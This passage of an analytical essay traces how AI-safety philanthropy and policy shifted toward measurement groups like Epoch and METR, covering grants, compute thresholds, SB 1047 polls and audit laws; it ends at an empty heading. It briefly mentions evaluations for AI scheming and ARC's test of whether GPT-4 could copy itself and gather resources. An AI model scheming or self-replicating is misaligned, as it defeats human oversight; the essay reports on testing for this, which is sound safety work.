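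The foundation's stated reasons don't distinguish between the motives either. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch's work on trends and forecasting in one sentence and gives no reason to prefer it to other work.

### The FTX collapse and the new funding bar

The FTX Foundation, funded by the leaders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, quickly became a major funder of longtermist projects and was briefly a serious rival to Open Philanthropy. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* cites a Forbes figure that the foundation had given away $160 million by September 2022. It guesses that 50 to 80 percent of the grants, or $80 million to $128 million, were broadly longtermist.

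FTX's collapse that November damaged the reputation of effective altruism, the movement to which many longtermists belong, and left many grantees looking for new funding. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. But it paused most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI risk, while it worked out how much it had to raise its standards. Karnofsky also attributed the tighter funding to the fall in Meta's share price, the growth of the longtermist community, and the foundation's own rising spending.

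The single-service organizations were also exposed to the loss of FTX money. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that it had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation and intended to return it to FTX's customers or creditors. It had not spent most of the money, and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. In the same month, November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant to ARC that was also for $1.25 million, which may be a coincidence. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* describes ARC's alignment research and doesn't mention model evaluations, although ARC Evals already existed.

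The pause lasted until around the end of the year. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described how the foundation set its new bar:

1. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, plus some that FTX-associated funders had made. The basic test was which of two grants they would choose if they could make only one. They used rough estimates of impact and their own intuitions.
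2. They worked out how much the foundation could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist money in 20 to 50 years.
3. They divided the ranked grants into tiers and considered what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.

They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers. Grants in the fifth tier had to meet extra conditions, including that they not take a huge amount of staff time to investigate. By dollar value, about 40 percent of the foundation's recent longtermist grantmaking would have reached the top four tiers, and about 70 percent the top five. So roughly 30 percent of that past spending would have fallen in the fifth tier, where funding depended partly on how much staff time a project took to assess.

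This condition is the closest the foundation came, in anything it published at the time, to stating a preference for work it could assess. It did not amount to a preference for measurement, because a renewal for a generalist group that the staff had known for ten years might take less time to investigate than a first grant to an unfamiliar group of data collectors. The foundation ranked its grants by judgments that outsiders could not check, and Karnofsky said that he had tried more formal estimates of value per dollar but had not found the results convincing enough to act on.

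This bothered some readers. One commenter, who was involved with the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, asked for the full list of tiers and compared the foundation unfavorably with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that openly explains which charities meet its standard. The commenter wrote that uncertainty about Open Philanthropy's standards made people more hesitant to start longtermist organizations. This is direct, if anecdotal, evidence that founders tried to anticipate the funder's judgments. Another commenter replied that readers would mistake a rating of one grant for a verdict on a whole organization. People from several organizations, including Rethink Priorities, offered to have their own ratings published. The full list would have shown whether strategy research ranked lower than measurement.

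The collapse came too late to have started the shift, though it may have sped it up. Open Philanthropy had already made its first grant to Epoch, of $1.96 million, in June 2022. According to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, Epoch had 13 staff, the equivalent of nine working full time, and was asking donors for $6.07 million to cover the two years from October 2023. In April 2023, with the higher bar in force, Open Philanthropy approved $6.92 million, about 14 percent more than Epoch had asked for and three and a half times the first grant.

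### Karnofsky's move toward evaluations

Karnofsky arranged a leave of absence from 8 March 2023, for about three months and possibly longer, to explore working directly on AI safety. He planned to start with safety standards, which are documented expectations that AI companies will not build or deploy systems that systematic evaluations show to be too risky. ARC was already working on such standards, and he wanted to help make them meaningfully protective while keeping them practical enough for the major companies to sign. Alexander Berger became the foundation's sole chief executive.

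He thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade, though he didn't put the chance above 50 percent, and he suspected he could help more through direct work than by making grants. He had also always hoped to build several organizations and hand each one over to others. Ease of assessment was not one of his reasons. He wanted evaluations because a standard that limits dangerous models can't be applied unless people can tell which models are dangerous.

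His position also suggests the less flattering explanation that money followed personal connections. According to METR's biographical page *Holden Karnofsky*, he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He thus helped run the main funder, advised the best-known testers and had a financial interest in companies whose models they tested. But personal connections alone can't explain why the money went to tests and data, because FHI's staff were also well connected to the same funder.

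### The money that went to FHI

FHI is the strongest counterexample to the view that Open Philanthropy wanted only work it could easily assess. In July 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, it recommended awards of up to £13.4 million over three years. It committed $12.25 million and made the rest depend on hiring. The money covered macrostrategy, which is among the hardest kinds of research to assess. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, which gives a slightly lower figure, called it the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy praised FHI's contributions to the study of advanced AI and hoped the money would bring talented new people into the field.

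Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1.59 million in May 2020 for FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers a chance to work on the long-term future. It gave the scholars programs another $3.12 million in 2021, the year Muehlhauser published his doubts about strategic clarity.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | FHI | Up to £13.4 million | Work on global catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy |
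| May 2020 | FHI | $1.59 million | Research scholars | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | FHI | $3.12 million | Research scholars | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2022 | Epoch | $1.96 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | ARC | $1.25 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2023 | Epoch | $6.92 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | METR | About $17 million | Testing AI agents | The Audacious Project |
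| April 2025 | Epoch | $8.5 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2026 | Epoch | $22.73 million | General support | Coefficient Giving |

Epoch's early grants were small by comparison with FHI's. A strong taste for legible work would have had to appear suddenly, between the 2021 grant to FHI's scholars and the 2022 grant to Epoch. A simpler explanation is that the foundation was willing to pay for both kinds of work, but by 2022 only one kind could readily absorb the money, because restrictions at Oxford had made it hard for FHI to hire. (The table leaves out a $4.13 million grant to Epoch, which Epoch dates to April 2024 and Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates to February 2025.)

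The foundation's earlier grantmaking was not purely generalist either. Of the 37 grants it lists as having some bearing on AI governance from 2015 to 2020, five went to FHI and two to AI Impacts. Many of the others paid for work at Washington think tanks or for narrower projects. In 2020, the foundation already counted better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems among the few goals it thought worth promoting, so its interest in testing predates the organizations that specialized in it.

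### METR's other donors

METR's growth depended much less on Open Philanthropy. The largest gift came through the Audacious Project, which is based at TED, the conference organization, and brings donors together behind a few large proposals each year. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. The project's donors include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. The same round also supported a team of forensic anthropologists in Argentina and a foundation that protects the Great Barrier Reef.

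METR describes the Audacious grant as its first institutional-scale funding. Its list of other supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. The list doesn't name Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others". So one funder's preferences can't account for METR. But the case supports a broader form of the explanation, because donors with no special interest in the far future could understand the purpose of a dangerous-capability test. In 2025, a commenter on a fundraising appeal called the grant some evidence that METR was well placed to raise money outside effective altruism.

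Measurement work had also become expensive. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR had to compete with AI companies for researchers, whose pay was rising steeply. At the time, METR had taken no payment from those companies for running evaluations. An organization that turns down its most obvious customers relies more on donors, and its running costs can be as large as those of the broad institutes. METR's share of the Canary money was of the same order of magnitude as FHI's 2018 grant.

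### The funder's later account

In November 2025, a newsletter from Open Philanthropy (2025) announced a series of essays on its approach to AI. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* divides the foundation's work into three pillars: visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means knowing what advanced AI systems can do and what risks they bring. The essay's key example of this work is model evaluations, including tests for scheming, for help with cyberattacks and for dangerous biological research. It then lists other valuable work, beginning with "strategic analysis and threat modeling", followed by forecasting, public awareness and journalism.

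The essay's order fits a preference for evaluations, but it doesn't show how the foundation spent its money. The essay was also written in retrospect, when the foundation was seeking other donors, and a test is easier to explain to donors than a strategic analysis. Berger and Oehlsen's own reason for supporting tests was that AI companies cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do. Without tests, a dangerous ability might be discovered only after millions of people were using the model. They also recalled that in the early years, when few useful interventions were obvious, the foundation gave grantees wide freedom and funded people who disagreed with one another.

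They present that tolerance of disagreement as a continuing policy. The foundation funded both a study that found that AI models could help untrained people develop pathogens and a RAND study that found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. It also awarded the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking about AI risk. A funder can only pay for work that may contradict it if it can judge the work apart from its conclusion, so this tolerance fits with a preference for work that is easy to assess. The tolerance also makes it less likely that staff simply chose measurements that would confirm their views.

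Spending figures are less complete than the essays. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported that the technical safety team spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on better benchmarks for AI agents, and that the foundation committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research overall. If the $50 million includes the $25 million, benchmarks received about half. The governance team supported work including "trend-tracking" and "strategic analysis", but Berger gave no amounts for either. Later totals will be harder to compile from the foundation's database, which generally leaves out money it directs for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15 percent of the funds it raised or directed in 2024.

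Berger also criticized the foundation's choices, but for spending too little on technical work. He blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointing results from earlier grants, and said the foundation had been slow to see that better AI models were making new research more valuable. His criticism makes the preference for work that could be assessed look more like a response to what AI had made possible than a fixed taste. The foundation also gave the measurement groups it favored considerable freedom. Most of Epoch's money, including the $22.73 million of October 2026, came as general support, which let Epoch choose its own questions.

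## The view that policymakers wanted numbers and test results

Policymakers, like donors, were a possible market for measurements. Epoch and the AI Policy Institute both listed them among the people they wanted to serve. An official can quote a number in a speech or write it into a rule, and can answer objections by pointing to the method used to measure it, without first having to win a debate about the long-term future. Bostrom's paper on openness is hard to use this way, because a law has to state whom it covers, and a court could hardly decide which developers' openness makes the race too close.

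### The proposal that governments measure AI

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued for such evidence the year before Epoch and ARC Evals began. They wrote that AI kept catching governments off guard, even though researchers had been developing the technologies for well over a decade. Governments already used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but to learn about AI they relied on methods such as convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard.

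The proposal distinguishes measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time. A government would learn little from one count of AI hacking tools, but repeated counts might show that attack tools were improving faster than defense tools, which would be a reason to spend more on defense.

Their best example of a measurement that led to change came from outside government. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial computer vision systems and found that they performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. IBM updated its systems in response, without any new law requiring it to. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups.

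Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the goals for measuring AI and keep the core data themselves, while contracting out some of the rest. They predicted that if governments didn't act, others would, and that the private sector would most likely fund measurement that served narrow commercial interests. Epoch and METR did take up the work, but philanthropists paid for most of Epoch's early work and much of METR's.

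Neither of them was an official, so their paper shows what two outsiders thought governments needed, which may differ from what governments were asking for. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had worked inside government, on policy for autonomous systems at the Pentagon. He said policymakers were "flying in the dark". *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) then projected how much computing power future models would use, so that regulators could plan for them.

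### How training compute got into law

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, was an early user of the compute data that Sevilla and colleagues collected. According to the OECD's *AI Compute and the Environment*, its expert group on AI compute and climate helps countries measure their own computing capacity, partly by counting the regions where large cloud companies operate. Because a country can host many data centers without anyone training a leading model there, the group could use data on individual models to see why capacity mattered, but not to measure it.

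Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* lists other official users. The British science department discussed Epoch's work in a paper on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre consulted Epoch, and Epoch gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. Epoch claimed "a direct impact on government policies", but these examples show officials consulting and citing it, and the report names no decision that Epoch's data changed.

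The most important policy use of this kind of data is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), whose lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI, gave 10^26 operations as an example of where a government might set the threshold. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, the Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure, as posing "systemic risk" and puts stricter duties on their providers.

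Both thresholds are round numbers, and no dataset shows that danger begins at either. What trend data can do is tell a drafter whom a threshold will cover, and when. The largest training runs of early 2022 used around 10^24 operations, two orders of magnitude short of 10^26. At the growth rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary milestone systems, 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the largest runs would reach the threshold in

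2 / 0.6 ≈ 3.3 years,

or around the middle of 2025. At their slower rate for the largest systems, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, it would take five years. A drafter in 2023 could therefore expect the rule to cover almost nobody at first and the leading companies a few years later. In September 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported that no publicly available model had yet crossed 10^26.

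The law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several reasons why compute is a useful measure for regulators. Outsiders can verify it after training, and a rule that covers only very large amounts doesn't affect universities and small companies, because that much compute is so expensive. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, which is probably its most useful property, because a duty to take precautions during training can't depend on a test of the finished model.

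Epoch's clearest contribution came after the American order, which had a separate threshold for models trained on biological data. Epoch checked its database and found one protein model above that threshold, and it also found that the order was ambiguous about models trained on a mix of biological and other data. Officials could use both findings, but neither had helped to choose the number. A paper led by somebody at a generalist group had already circulated the idea of a threshold at 10^26, so this example doesn't show officials turning away from generalists toward measurement.

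### Whether compute tracks risk

The thresholds are less exact than they look because there is no agreed standard for counting training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of a model's main training, while the EU Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The unit also causes confusion. ABC News described 10^26 as a number of operations per second, which is a speed, but the rules concern the total number of operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares that total to the distance a car has traveled.

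More fundamentally, critics objected that the size of a training run doesn't reliably show how dangerous a model is. ABC News quoted Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's non-profit research division, as finding "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a model of that size were needed to cure cancer. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought the metric had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete, because developers were getting more out of smaller models.

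A calculation shows how fast this could happen. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms for language models were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. Three years contain four such periods, and 2^4 = 16. If the trend held, a developer in October 2026 could match a 10^26 model of October 2023 with about

10^26 / 16 ≈ 6 × 10^24

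operations, which is below even the European threshold. A fixed line would let through increasingly capable small models while covering more and more of the large ones, including some that had become routine.

Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Lennart Heim, one of Epoch's founders, and Leonie Koessler called training compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Defenders generally treat a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, such as evaluations. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for AI safety laws, told ABC News that flaws in the metric were a poor argument for doing nothing. The filter argument works well against Horowitz's objection, since a harmless large model would be tested and then released, but it does little to answer Jernite, because a dangerous small model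 would never be selected for testing.

One proposed fix for compute thresholds is to keep updating them. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested a formula that would adjust the threshold as new models improved on standard benchmarks, and LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. The other is to regulate large AI developers instead of models, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed. Such a law would still apply to a leading company that achieved the same abilities with less compute, though it could miss a small company that did so. LawAI preferred compute thresholds for the time being because they are clear and verifiable.

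### Test results as evidence

Model evaluations entered policy mainly through promises by companies. In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to have both insiders and outsiders test their models before release. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Security Institute, took on ARC Evals as a partner the same year. Governments were also writing more AI laws that might need test results. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) cites a Stanford count across 128 countries, in which relevant laws rose from one in 2016 to 28 by 2023.

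California then tried to make the promises legally binding. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for the ability to cause critical harm. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, presented the bill as putting into law what the largest companies had already agreed to do.

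Wiener also used test results to defend the bill, in a letter quoted by ABC News that replied to an attack from Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote that the compute threshold would exempt many models already known to be incapable of critical harm, and that developers' existing public models had undergone tests for highly hazardous capabilities. The demand explanation predicts this use of evidence. But Wiener claimed more than the tests could support because, as with ARC's test of GPT-4, a model's failure on a test can't prove that it lacks an ability.

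Official interest in testing has survived a change of government. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" but directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the results, rather than training compute, will determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

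Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, bet that officials had classified the process to hide their failure to agree on anything better than 10^26. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, the blog post that quotes him, raises the concern that the 30-day window could shut out independent testers such as METR. It also predicts that the National Security Agency will have a central role. Whittlestone and Clark had wanted governments to build this sort of capacity themselves. If governments do, they may want more test results but have less need for outside testers.

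Policymakers will still need to know what to test for. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends tracking capabilities with accurate threat models and benchmarks that match them. It adds that work on threat models is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Threat modeling is closer to what the generalist groups did than testing is, so demand for tests can also create some demand for strategy.

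### Polls on SB 1047

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,000 California voters online about SB 1047 on 9 July 2024, while the legislature was considering the bill. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that 59 percent of respondents supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. Among those who worked in the technology industry, 64 percent supported it and 17 percent opposed it.

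The question in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. In the question's summary of the debate, supporters worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents thought the law would create needless red tape, drive companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers the most, and the summary also had them accusing supporters of "fear mongering". That accusation is more an insult than a reason to oppose the bill, so a skeptic could fairly complain that it took up space that could have gone to the opponents' arguments.

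When the bill passed the Senate 29 to 9, Wiener's office said in a release that polls had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" and that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. The office named no pollster, but the second claim matches AIPI's July result. That claim was weak because the gap between tech workers and all voters was five points, while the margin of error was 5.2 points for the whole sample and would be larger for a subgroup. "Bipartisan" was also somewhat generous, since 44 percent of Republicans supported the bill and 33 percent opposed it.

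According to the same release, 70 percent of AI researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority, and 73 percent had substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. These figures match those in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. A politician who wanted numbers could get them from a generalist group too.

Other pollsters got very different results. *August 2024 statewide survey polling memo SB 1047* (2024) reports that more voters opposed the bill than supported it in a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, itself an opponent. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) describes a national survey that a co-sponsor of the bill commissioned from YouGov. AIPI ran another poll while Anthropic was lobbying for amendments and announced it in *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*.

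To answer criticism of its earlier polls, AIPI wrote another with Ball, who was then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and was skeptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* prints the new question, which put the opponents' case first and gave them a better argument, that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI and could even hinder AI safety research. The question also mentioned that the bill would create a new state board and let the attorney general sue.

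| Poll on SB 1047, 2024 | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 1,000 California voters | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| Chamber of Commerce memo, August | Likely California voters | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| AIPI, during lobbying over amendments | California voters | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% support, 25% oppose |
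| Economic Security Project Action, September | Registered voters nationwide | 80% want the governor to sign |

The joint poll is good evidence against the charge that AIPI's wording had produced its result. The bill led by 37 points, almost the same as its 39-point lead in July. But the lead fell to 26 points when the pollsters set out the arguments on both sides, and to 15 when they named the politicians, scientists and organizations in each camp. Most voters had probably thought little about the bill, so the polls measured their reactions to a short description more than a settled opinion. Legislators therefore had less reason to think that voters would remember how anyone voted.

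Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September, although AIPI had found in July that 52 percent of voters wanted him to sign it and only 14 percent wanted a veto. The polls were meant to influence his decision, but criticism of compute thresholds seems more likely to have done so. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

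Newsom then asked a group of experts for a different kind of evidence. According to a later release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, their task included "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models and their capabilities". That comes close to describing Epoch's and METR's work. Legislation followed the request, although asking for more evidence can also be a way to postpone a decision. In 2025, California enacted Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which put companies' voluntary safety practices, including evaluations, into law.

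### Laws that require outside checks

A law that requires an outside check creates steadier demand than officials who cite measurements, since they can ignore the next one but companies must keep buying the service the law requires. Illinois passed such a law, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the California and New York AI safety laws don't require independent audits.

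The Illinois law also combines several kinds of number. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which the bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly sets at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nobody can measure that harm in advance, so the law uses other figures to decide who must prepare for it. Cooley (2026) explains that the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The compute threshold is therefore still in use, although the federal order that introduced it is no longer in force.

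From 2028, each of these large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks the developer's compliance with the law and assesses its internal controls. Much of that work would resemble a financial audit, and a large accounting firm could hire the specialists to do it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a broader job, in which the auditor examines a model's risks and the measures against them and so would need to know how to test a model. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models, which helps organizations like METR under either reading.

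A separate provision creates demand for model tests more directly. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose publicly to what extent outside evaluators took part, even if none did.

Demand for outside checks may spread to the federal level. In 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed that the government accredit private organizations to work inside AI companies, assess their safety practices and alert regulators to failures. After Trump's June order, Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that advocates wanted Congress to make the government's reviews mandatory. Trahan's proposal would create a market for private inspectors, whereas mandatory government reviews would rely on federal agencies.

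These laws came years after the single-service organizations began, so they can help explain why such organizations last but not why anyone founded them. The market for audits may also be small, because few companies both train models of this size and earn more than $500 million a year. The Illinois law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, yet the developer hires the auditor. This could be awkward for METR, which had avoided taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations and would probably have to start charging them for audits.

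## The view that neutral-looking organizations were trusted more

On this view, organizations that measured AI without taking sides reached people whom the generalist strategy groups could not, so policy work shifted toward those organizations. For example, someone who rejects longtermism can still use Epoch's growth rate for training compute, but can easily dismiss Bostrom's paper on openness because part of its argument depends on how much weight future generations deserve.

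A measurement is also worth less to readers who think its maker wants a particular answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives even odds that a model is dangerous. A neutral tester would raise the alarm about 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones, so an alarm should raise the reader's estimate to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80 percent.

A tester who hopes to alarm people might do so for 90 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones. An alarm from this tester should raise the estimate only to

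0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

Readers have no reason to discount a result that goes against what they think the tester wanted. If either tester gives the all-clear, the reader's estimate should fall to 20 percent. In ARC's test of GPT-4, for example, people who worried about an AI takeover found that the model probably could not copy itself and gather resources. A skeptic could believe that finding without thinking the testers were neutral. But a reader who suspects testers of being too close to AI companies will discount reassuring results instead of alarming ones. A tester who wants to convince everyone therefore has to look independent of both the people who fear AI and the companies that build it.

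### Porter's argument about distrust

The historian Theodore Porter's 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* explains why numbers carry authority. In UCLA's *Theodore Porter*, a summary of his own work, he describes systematic calculation as a response to politics in which people distrust elites and, to some extent, experts. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification "a technology of distance". Members of a close-knit group can rely on unwritten judgment, but strangers can't check it, so convincing them requires explicit rules.

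Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before anyone could authorize construction. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and rarely questioned its calculations, but utilities and railroads, which stood to lose business, questioned them often. The Corps also fought the Bureau of Reclamation for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California, and the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. In Porter's account, the Corps moved toward uniform rules because powerful rivals had cast doubt on its judgment.

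Some of this fits AI policy well. The strategic discussions Muehlhauser described were private conversations among a small group of veterans, and outsiders could not audit them. The Kings River dispute also resembles the fight over SB 1047, in which each side had its own polls.

The argument fits the founders' motives less well. Opponents forced the Corps to defend its numbers, but Epoch's founders faced no comparable pressure when they collected their compute data. Porter's accountants also had to give up much of their freedom to interpret. They certified standard figures and offered no opinion on whether a firm was sound. METR has kept that freedom, so readers of its work have to trust its experts as well as its scores. In the podcast interview *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), Barnes said the organization's central task is to recommend evaluations and judge whether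 an evaluation was any good.

### What a broad reputation cost

From late 2022, three events made it more costly to be associated with effective altruism and longtermism.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. He had been effective altruism's most famous donor, and the connection to him embarrassed groups that shared his stated philosophy for longer than the loss of money affected them.

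In January 2023, Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 mailing-list email in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views, but many readers found the apology inadequate, and some critics connected the email with his later writing on human enhancement. Oxford investigated and, by Bostrom's account, concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. FHI was unusually exposed to such a controversy because its reputation depended heavily on its founder and its research covered many sensitive subjects.

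That October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention from present harms, such as bias and misinformation, to speculative catastrophes. Horizon replied that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or pursue particular policies. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) retold the story in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". Politico introduced effective altruism as the movement that Bankman-Fried had made famous, so the FTX scandal was still affecting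 coverage of AI policy eleven months later.

It is hard to argue that the scandals created the neutral organizations, because Epoch and ARC Evals both existed before FTX fell. The AI Policy Institute opened after the first two events, but it openly campaigned for limits on AI. The scandals did give founders good reason to prefer an organization that published data and said nothing about the far future, and they may have helped the neutral organizations grow.

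The Politico article also suggests that a narrow product offers limited protection from criticism. Its targets included the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose concrete work on semiconductors Muehlhauser had found useful. The center's spokesperson said it had complete discretion over its research, and the Center for a New American Security said it took no institutional positions on policy. The article still included both centers because the critics objected to who funded them. Epoch, which got nearly all its listed donations from the same foundation, was open to the same objection.

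### How METR and Epoch described their independence

METR has described its independence in terms of both money and advocacy. Barnes told Filan that METR was "not an advocacy group". Using an example from animal welfare, she compared its staff to "the people who go and measure the air quality in the chicken barn", rather than those who write angry letters or make undercover recordings.

Barnes was answering a question about a non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving OpenAI. She thought it had little practical effect, since confidentiality rules already covered most of what she knew about the company, and she had sold her OpenAI shares by the end of 2023. METR's evaluations with AI companies had also been confidential, and METR had to ask permission before publishing related research.

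METR now states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant number of free tokens from them. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This is stricter than the policy in Barnes's fundraising appeal, which allowed such donations if they made up less than half of METR's funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. In the appeal, she acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

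Yet METR did have a policy agenda. Barnes had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies with Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk. Under such a policy, a company specifies which test results would make it stop building more powerful models until it had adequate protections. METR encouraged companies to adopt these policies, although Barnes estimated that policy made up only about 10 percent of its work. A conditional promise can appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because those who think AI is harmless expect never to have to keep it. METR could therefore promote the policies without first persuading people to agree on how fast AI should advance.

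Epoch AI does not make policy recommendations. It says that it does no lobbying and is "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good. It might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would cover and add that lawmakers who want to keep the number small will have to raise the threshold, but it would not tell them whether to raise it. Unlike METR, it takes paid work from AI companies, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

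These policies are weaker evidence about 2022. At its launch, Epoch AI stressed its closeness to Open Philanthropy, which would be odd for an organization whose main appeal was its distance from that community. ARC Evals is better evidence that neutrality was an early aim, because it said it took no position on the speed of AI progress while it was still part of ARC.

### Who used the numbers

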